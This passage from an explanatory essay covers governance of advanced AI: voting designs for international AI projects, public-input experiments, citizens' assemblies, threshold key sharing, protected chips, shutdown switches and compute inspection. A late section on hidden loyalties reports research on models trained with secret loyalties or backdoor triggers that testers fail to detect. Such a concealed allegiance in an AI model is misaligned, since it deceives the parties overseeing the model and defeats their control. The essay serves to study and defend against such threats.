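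The most inclusive design is a project led by the United Nations, which Forethought considers more legitimate than its own proposal but less feasible. It would be more likely to include China but would require more concessions to authoritarian governments. Baruch's proposed authority was meant to have much the same membership, and disagreement between two countries was enough to stop it.

A project open to every country would have to decide how to weight their votes. With one vote per country, a two-thirds majority of the UN's 193 members could represent only about 8% of the world's people. With votes weighted by population, India and China would together have about 35% and could block any decision that needed two thirds. Neither method would give much influence to the United States, which has most of the leading developers and could decline to join.

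Intelsat's permanent terms suggest a compromise. Large users had more votes on the board that ran the satellites. Groups of at least five smaller members from the same region could also claim a seat regardless of their investment, up to a limit of five such seats. All countries had equal votes in the assembly. A universal AI body could similarly let its main funders run the project but require the assembly's approval for a few irreversible steps, such as publishing weights or building superintelligence. The treaty would need to give the assembly this power from the beginning, because the funders would have little reason to grant it later.

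An AI project could admit more countries without giving each of them the technology. Intelsat's members could use all inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but the same rule would be reckless for a dangerous AI system. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a defender of the Intelsat model replied that an AI project could share only some information and require strong security from members and contractors. Countries could then vote on how an AI system is used without receiving a copy. But representatives who cannot examine the system themselves would need trusted inspectors, or they would have to rely on what the funders told them.

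Forethought's proposed coalition would be easier to create than a universal body, but less legitimate. Intelsat began as a small group of allies and grew to 79 members in under seven years. Starting small is therefore reasonable if members are bound to widen control later. For AI, the founding treaty should at least set a date for reducing the leading country's share of votes and specify the new limit on that share, because the country may be too strong to persuade later.

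### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two leading AI powers are still far from shared control. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

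The incident channel could be useful if, for example, AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other and its government had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But the September announcements did not limit training, allow either side to inspect the other's data centres or give anyone a vote over another country's models. Trump had also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

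These steps cover roughly the first stage of the path that Scher and colleagues sketched, and part of the second. Both countries can take them without giving up a weapon or a lead, so they avoid the problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. That problem will return when one side has to let inspectors in or stop a training run before it can be sure that the other will do the same.

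## Could citizens decide directly?

In 2016 Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He added that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why a few people got to decide what happened to him. According to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, he had been reading James Madison's notes on the convention that wrote the US Constitution. In 2024 Marcus asked in *Sam Altman, then and now* what had become of the "wide swaths of the world".

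No such election has followed. Instead, developers have asked members of the public for advice on how models should behave, then decided themselves what to do with it. In his April 2026 principles, Altman again called for democratic processes but did not specify one.

### What developers and governments have tried

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would test democratic ways to write rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 people and suggested questions such as when an assistant may give medical advice. The results were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

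The teams learned more about how to consult the public than about what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that opinions often changed from day to day, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, drafted guidelines with American participants on divisive subjects, including vaccines. Every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

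Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* dismissed the programme as a "thin patina of legitimacy", because no participant could make an authoritative decision. That is a little harsh on a first trial, since binding a company to an untested method would have been reckless. The criticism applies better to later exercises, which still left every decision to the developer.

Anthropic went further in one respect, by training a model on what the public wrote. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The sample excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them through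 Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training on principles could not achieve, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

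A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to qualify. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.57 and the statement would fail, even if the first group were twice as large, so that 83% of all participants agreed.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model was a research model, though, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic used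 only one of the public's principles to train a model it released.

OpenAI returned to the subject in August 2025 with a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts. An AI system ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

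The 80% figure is weak evidence of public consent. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the AI system's rankings. The participants never saw the proposals based on their answers, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood what they meant.

Governments have also mostly asked citizens for advice. In the European Union, about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member countries took part in a three-month panel on democracy, whose topics included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which will "inform" its work.

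### From advice to authority

In 1969 the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder that runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and counted it as a form of tokenism, because people who are consulted may have no influence on the decision. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, adapt her ladder into four tiers:

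- **Consumer-based:** people use AI services and may fill in a survey.
- **Led by private organisations:** companies take some public input but keep control.
- **Government-controlled:** the state sets the rules and may consult the public.
- **Citizen-controlled:** citizens have real authority, for example through assemblies that oversee deployment, or collective ownership of training data.

These tiers describe who is in charge of a whole system, so they can hide large differences within a tier. A government might ignore a citizens' panel or promise to obey it, and both arrangements would count as government-controlled. Ovadya and colleagues measure instead how much power a developer or government has given up over one particular decision:

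| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer alone |
| L1 | The developer, after asking for advice when and on what it likes |
| L2 | The public process writes finished rules, which take effect unless the developer amends or vetoes them by a procedure set beforehand |
| L3 | The public process, with no veto for the developer unless a rule proves infeasible |
| L4 | The same, and the process starts automatically when an agreed condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model |
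| L5 | Public bodies, which also decide when and how to use such processes |

On this scale, none of the exercises held so far to gather public views on AI gets past L1.

| Exercise | Participants | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | At least 500 people required for each of ten teams | Tests of methods, some draft guidelines | L1 at most |
| OpenAI's alignment assembly, June 2023 | 1,000 demographically representative Americans | Ranked priorities for making AI safe | L1 |
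| Anthropic's public principles, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Principles for a research model | L1 |
| Meta's Community Forums on AI | Intended to be representative | Advice on policies and products | L1 |
| OpenAI's study of its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Material for proposed changes | L1 |
| EU citizens' panel on democracy | About 150 people chosen at random | 23 recommendations | L1 |

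According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI promised only to consider the results of the June 2023 assembly and respond to them. Participants rejected a "Wild West" approach and wanted regulation. Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's experiment could have reached a higher level, L2, if the company had fixed its criteria for editing and accepting the principles in advance, and L3 if it had also promised to adopt those principles.

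A process can rank at a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual social media posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but it was not designed to represent the public. Meta's forums are meant to be representative but have no authority. A citizens' assembly with control over part of a model specification would need to represent the public and have authority.

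### A citizens' assembly that writes part of a specification

Suppose a developer agrees to be bound by rules that 150 citizens of one country write on how its models may influence users' political views. This arrangement would be L3. The subject suits an assembly because the company has its own political interests and because the subject needs group discussion. OpenAI admits that its 2025 participants judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion.

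The developer should have no part in recruiting a citizens' assembly. An independent organisation sends invitations to random addresses, then draws members by lot from those who accept, so that the assembly matches the population by age, sex, region, education and attitude to AI. Attitude matters because volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Members need pay and childcare, or people with demanding jobs and families will decline.

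**Briefing.** *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests three months of training for a similar body. Experts from government and industry would prepare the material, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would help vet it. That gives developers a chance to influence members before the members have discussed anything. It would be better for critics of the company to prepare part of the material and for members to call their own witnesses. Members should also try the model themselves, including a version with weaker restrictions on political persuasion.

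**Deliberation.** Small groups discuss the problem and draft rules. One draft might let a model argue for a political position when a user asks, but forbid it from trying to change anyone's vote unprompted. Members then apply the draft to difficult cases, such as a user who asks which party would be better for a small farm. This forces them to decide what the model should do when principles conflict, a decision Anthropic's experiment left to the model. The developer could steer the result by supplying the first drafts. Anthropic opened its own exercise with 21 sample statements, seven based on its existing principles. Huang and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, but a first draft would probably matter more to 150 people with limited time.

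**Voting.** A rule should need two thirds of the votes, or 100 out of 150. With a simple majority, a rule that only 45% of the public supported would still pass in about one assembly in ten, just because of who happened to be drawn. With a two-thirds threshold, this would almost never happen. (The calculation assumes a purely random draw and ignores any change of mind during the discussions.)

Anthropic's training method needs instructions for choosing between answers, so its researchers changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI system uses such instructions to choose between pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the chosen ones. *C3AI* (2025) reports that specific instructions control detailed behaviour better than general ones. The assembly's rule would therefore become several instructions, and a small change of wording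 could weaken it.

The developer has the most influence at this stage. It chooses the practice prompts, and a rule about elections will have little effect if few prompts mention elections. It can also give other parts of the specification priority over the assembly's rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that concern the higher levels of its own hierarchy of instructions. To limit the developer's influence, the assembly could elect ten members to approve the final wording and the range of prompts. The agreement should state which rules, if any, can override the assembly's. If the developer claims that a rule is infeasible, an outside panel should decide whether it is.

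Neither Anthropic's experiment nor earlier work measured directly whether a model follows each principle it was trained on. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes early results on how well its models keep to the document, but the company ran those tests itself. To check independently whether a model follows the assembly's rule, outside testers would write prompts the developer had never seen, including the members' difficult cases. They would compare the model with another trained without the rule, as Anthropic did with its two models. Members would also judge a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

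A model that passes all 1,000 tests of the rule could still break it up to about 0.3% of the time. With a million political conversations a day, that is up to 3,000 violations daily, so testing has to continue after release. The agreement also needs a penalty for failure, such as a duty to retrain the model within a month or withdraw it from political topics.

Even if all this works, the developer still chose the subject. A company could let citizens set the rule on political persuasion while it alone decides whether to train a more dangerous successor. It could also drop the citizens' rule from its next model unless the agreement covers successors. An L4 agreement would reduce this problem by listing several subjects in advance and requiring a new assembly before each major release.

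Frazier's own proposal would bind the government instead of the developer. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three complete specifications every two years, and federal agencies would buy only models trained on one of them. Developers, research groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. A developer could refuse to take part but would lose federal contracts. This council would be easier to start than an assembly with direct power over a company, but its members would choose among documents that others had written.

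### Objections to citizen control

People chosen by lot know less about AI than engineers do. Mushkani and colleagues reply that citizens can set values and aims while specialists handle the technical details. This division works well for deciding how much a machine should influence voters, because engineers have no special knowledge of that question. It works less well when the values depend on a technical forecast, such as how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. Citizens would then have to choose between experts who disagree, as juries sometimes do.

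The New Atlantis also argues that people cannot deliberate well about something they have not yet seen. It imagines a summit on the steam engine in 1712, with monarchs and peasants invited, and argues that probably no one there could have foreseen the industrial revolution. But the inventor could not have foreseen it either, so the example supports rules that people revise often rather than leaving the decision to him. In the Collective Dialogues project, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause requiring regular updates.

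Assemblies are also slow. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds during a three-month panel. Ovadya and colleagues answer that better methods can speed up deliberation, and that a process inside a company can still move faster than legislation. AI tools help with some of the work. One halved the time needed to analyse responses to a public consultation in Cambridge, England, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). But automation can miss things that a person would notice. In OpenAI's 2025 study, a researcher saw that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated process missed this. A more reliable answer is to write rules that apply to every successor model, so that citizens do not have to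 meet again for each one.

Representing the whole world is much harder. If 150 people were drawn at random from all of humanity, about 50 would come from India and China, and the chance of including anyone from Azerbaijan, where Bostrom and colleagues' villager lives, would be only about one in six. Language is another barrier. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that speech recognition tools struggled with major Philippine languages. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to influence international AI governance, wants to combine community assemblies with global deliberation. Regional assemblies could avoid some disagreements by setting different defaults for their own users, but they could not settle a question such as whether to release a model that might attack computers anywhere, because people in every region would bear the risk. A global assembly has the same difficulty with numbers as a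 vote by countries, but drawing members by lot at least gives each person an equal chance of a seat.

A persuasive AI could undermine any of these bodies. Manipulating 150 people takes less effort than manipulating an electorate, and a company with billions at stake would have reason to try. The experiments so far are weak evidence about this danger, because nobody gains much by rigging advice that a developer can ignore. A small assembly is also easier to protect. The organisers can keep members' names secret until the vote, hold the discussions in person, and ban AI tools from the company whose rules are being discussed. Members would still use their own AI assistants at home between sessions, and a company's model might influence them there without anyone noticing. Testers should therefore check the model's answers on the assembly's subject while the assembly is sitting.

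Minorities have reason to fear an assembly too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Anthropic's process as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus gives some protection, but only to groups the software detects, and it found just two. A small religious community might be spread across both and have no effect on either score. A group that makes up 1% of the population has about a 22% chance of having no member in a random assembly of 150. Reserved seats would help, but the more dependable protection is a list of rights that no assembly can vote away, with an appeal to a court or an independent panel. The same list would protect individual choice. Ovadya and colleagues agree with libertarian critics that users should make most decisions about their own AI, as long as other people do not bear the consequences.

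### Which decisions suit an assembly?

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for making a decision democratically when it affects outsiders, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Their examples include limits on relationships between people and AI, the safety a model must demonstrate before release, and big changes to models that many users depend on emotionally or financially.

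Under the worked design, the decision must also be able to wait some months, and members must be able to see the relevant evidence. Rules on political persuasion, privacy or the treatment of children meet both conditions. Citizens do not need to choose the training code, and details of unpatched security flaws are too dangerous to show to 150 people.

An emergency shutdown is the clearest example of a decision too urgent for citizens to make directly. If a model is breaking into hospital computers, someone has to stop it within minutes, and an assembly might need a week to gather. Citizens could still decide in advance who may order a shutdown, what harm justifies one and how long it may last without review. Engineers and officials would keep the authority to act during the emergency, and a new assembly could afterwards examine what happened and change the rules.

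## Can shared control be enforced by technical means?

A citizens' assembly, a trust or a group of governments may have a legal right to stop a model, but the people who run the computers have to carry out the order. The police can enter a company's buildings if it refuses, but nobody can do that to a powerful state. Under Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, half of the computing power would be in the United States. If American officials seized that half once the project had built AGI, the other eight founders could protest or stop supplying chips, but neither step would recover the weights.

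Forethought therefore adds two technical safeguards against an American takeover. The project would keep the weights encrypted "if technically feasible", and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

### Threshold key sharing

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a key, which is a long secret number. Threshold key sharing splits the key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using the cryptographer Adi Shamir's method. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) gives the example of eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary locks,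 and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each holder a single number.

The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x. The key is the line's value at x = 0.

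| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The first and second holders can recover the key by comparing their shares. From x = 1 to x = 2 the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so going back one step from x = 1 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third holders see a change of 5 − 10 = −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 7. The second and third holders see a change of 3 in one step, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

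One holder alone learns nothing about the key. The first holder knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. A key of 7 fits if the random number was 3, and a key of 4 fits if it was 6. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one random number, so all eleven remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help, because the share does not contain the missing information.

For six of nine founders, the line becomes a curve with five random numbers, a polynomial of degree five:

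key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the curve's value at a different point, from x = 1 to x = 9. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five reveal nothing about the key. The arithmetic replaces 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key. The key can still be recovered if up to three founders lose their shares, and any four founders can block a decryption by refusing to take part.

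With equal shares, however, 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the United States, so its allies could decrypt the weights without it. The United States would probably reject that. Shamir's method can give important holders more than one share. If the United States held four shares, each other founder held one, and decryption required nine, the other eight founders could not decrypt the weights without the United States, and it would need five of them.

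The founders can also replace their shares without changing the key by choosing a new curve with the same constant term. In the small example, the line 7 + 8x gives new shares of 4, 1 and 9. A thief who stole the first holder's old share (10) and the second holder's new one (1) would calculate the wrong key, 8. If the founders replace the shares regularly, a thief must therefore steal enough of them between one replacement and the next.

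Whoever sets up the scheme knows the whole key and might keep it, or give someone a false share. To prevent both, the founders would need two existing kinds of cryptographic method, one that lets holders check that their shares are consistent and another that lets them create the key jointly so that nobody ever has all of it.

### Decrypted weights

Key sharing protects a model's weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. In Shamir's example, a machine that signs a company's cheques assembles the key from three executives' cards, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. A model, by contrast, may run for months on many chips. If the data centre's host copies the decrypted weights during that time, it has a version that needs no key. The host could keep that copy even if the founders agreed to encrypt the model again.

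The same problem exists earlier, because training produces unencrypted weights on many machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one remedy, called "model locking". The chips would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could use the weights outside an approved environment without a key from an oversight body. The developer could still misuse the model inside that environment.

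Another approach is to split the model itself, giving each party a different part of the weights. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed this in a DeepMind paper, *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, and tested how much training someone with one part would need to restore the model's performance. The difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing weights than on their number. Splitting a model therefore makes theft harder but not impossible, and a state with large data centres might have enough computing power to do it.

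Cryptographic methods can also perform calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout. This would prevent the host from copying the weights, but these methods need far more computing power than ordinary calculation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists using them to share control of a model as an unsolved problem.

### Protected hardware

A more practical option is a chip that decrypts the weights only inside an area its owner cannot read. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this confidential computing. It could work with shared keys as follows:

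1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it measures the software loaded on it and signs a report with that key.
3. The founders check that the report matches software they have approved. This check is called attestation.
4. If enough founders are satisfied, they send their shares, and the protected system assembles the key and decrypts the weights.

The host would supply the building and electricity but could not read the model. The approved software would also have to limit what leaves the protected area, or an insider could send the weights out along with ordinary answers.

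This technology improved during 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reported that protection on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation that also encrypts the links between chips in one system. That may be enough to run a large model, but training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, and protecting that many is harder.

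Protected chips also have a poor record against determined attackers. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke an earlier Intel design, in some cases by causing faults in the chip. Commercial products mainly protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company's software, but a government that controls the building can open the machines and take as long as it needs. The founders would also have to trust NVIDIA, because the attestation reports depend on its keys. The United States might order NVIDIA to approve false reports.

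Ansari argues that hardware for treaties need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. That standard is reasonable for a chip that counts calculations, because inspectors who find a broken seal can still shut down the site. But it is too weak for protecting model weights, because a thief would already have a copy by the time anyone found the evidence.

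### Shutdown switches and scattered data centres

A shared shutdown switch would let other countries stop a model even if they could not recover its weights. But if the switch sends a signal to a data centre, the host can block it by disconnecting the cable. A safer design makes the chips stop when no signal arrives. In the designs Ansari reviews, a chip needs a new digital licence at regular intervals, and a majority of governments might have to sign each one. Without a licence, the chip stops or, in one version, falls to 1% of its normal performance.

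Such switches do not yet exist for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms of this type take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become common enough. Counting from April 2026, they would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. A handover before then would have to rely on ordinary power switches, with foreign inspectors present to use them.

Giving every founder a switch would also cause mistaken or hostile shutdowns. If each of nine founders independently had a 5% chance per year of stopping the project wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be 37%. Requiring two founders to act together would cut it to about 7%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues more generally that shared control is worth little if the parties stop the system too often for it to be useful.

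Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. It suggests a milder alternative, in which each founding country owns a fixed part of the chips and can destroy only those. A country that broke the agreement would keep its own chips and lose the others.

Spreading the data centres over several countries has a similar effect, because a host can seize only what is on its territory. But if the project's computing power grew in line with its planned training runs, half of it would still support runs 1.5 to 5 times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out. Scattering the data centres would weaken an American takeover, but it would still be attractive, so the encryption would still matter.

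### Inspecting computing power

A country could also leave the shared model secured and train a successor elsewhere. Preventing this requires monitoring the chips used for training. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this work into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They think the first two are technically possible now. Inspectors can shut down a known site as a last resort, and governments can track each chip from the factory because so few companies make advanced chips and their parts.

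Even at a known site, it is hard to tell what the chips are doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited calculations leave no physical traces that inspectors could tell apart. In tests that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

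Hidden sites are the weakest point of technical enforcement. Satellites can reliably find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, because its cooling equipment is conspicuous. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Scher and colleagues would prohibit unmonitored groups of more than 16 such chips, but satellites can reliably find only sites about 600 times that size. Finding smaller sites would have to depend on informants, sales records and electricity bills.

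Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 10,000 hidden chips could match the training of DeepSeek's V3.2 in about 12 days and Grok 4 in about four years. 100,000 chips could match Grok 4's training in about five months. Inspection can therefore stop a country from secretly training the largest models quickly, but it would probably miss smaller ones, which become more capable as training methods improve.

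The table summarises how ready these tools were in 2026, mostly following Ansari's ratings.

| Tool | What it would add | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold key sharing | A small group cannot open stored weights | Established and in use |
| Protected hardware | The host can run a model without reading it | On sale, but not proven against a state that holds the machines |
| Licences built into chips | Chips stop unless enough parties renew permission | Needs research and development |
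| Joint digital approval of training runs | Nobody can start a successor alone on these chips | Speculative, with no prototype |
| Data centres in several countries | A seizure yields only part of the computing power | Possible now, if governments agree |
| Inspection of declared sites | Outsiders can check the equipment and order a shutdown | Possible now, but needs many inspectors |
| Search for hidden sites | A secret successor becomes harder to train | Works mostly above 10,000 chips, if nobody hides them |

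### Hidden loyalties

Even perfect locks would not help if the model had a secret loyalty to one of the parties, the same kind of loyalty that could make AI-enabled coups possible. Six founders might follow every rule for opening the model, and it would still serve its developer.

In the most sophisticated form of secret loyalty, a model works for someone across many situations without needing a secret signal. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models lack the abilities this requires but could gain them soon. Simpler forms already exist. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can train open models to have loyalties that testers fail to detect when they see only the models' answers.

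A recipient therefore has to inspect how the developer trained the model. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data, and a team that could only question the model failed. Checking a sample of the data would not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 250 malicious documents can plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes, and a sample could miss them because a frontier model is trained on far more text than anyone can read.

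Recipients would need records of where the data came from, logs that the developer cannot alter, and their own experts present during training. These experts would also need to examine the unencrypted weights, which the locks are supposed to prevent. One solution is to run their tests inside protected hardware and release only the results. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the available defences underdeveloped, so an inspection that found nothing would lower the risk of a hidden loyalty but could not rule it out.

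### How many holders should have to agree?

Shamir warned that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". This happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts on such systems. It needed all three trustees to decrypt the results of its 2025 election. Schneier explains in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association had to annul the vote because one of them lost his key. The journalist Turner reports that it planned to require only two of the three for the rerun.

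An association can repeat an election, but founders who could not decrypt a model during an emergency, for instance to defend hospitals against a cyberattack, might not get a second chance. A low threshold for decryption reduces that risk but makes it easier for a few corrupt or intimidated governments to take the weights. Suppose each of nine founders has a one in ten chance of being unreachable when the others need it, and a one in ten chance of joining a plot to take the weights.

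| Founders needed | Chance that too few respond | Chance that enough join a plot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 19 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 of 9 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 9 of 9 | 61% | 1 in a billion |

Forethought's choice of six favours protection against a plot, which makes sense for an irreversible act such as giving one country the decrypted weights. In practice, both risks would be higher than in the table because the founders are not independent. Several depend on American military protection, and one cyberattack could disable many of them at once.

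The founders can set different thresholds for different decisions. Stopping a model for a few days could require two or three approvals, restarting it on approved machines could require five, and publishing the weights could require eight. The low threshold for stopping needs a time limit so that a small group cannot keep the model shut down by itself. It also needs an exception for systems that hospitals or power grids depend on, because suddenly shutting those down could cause deaths.
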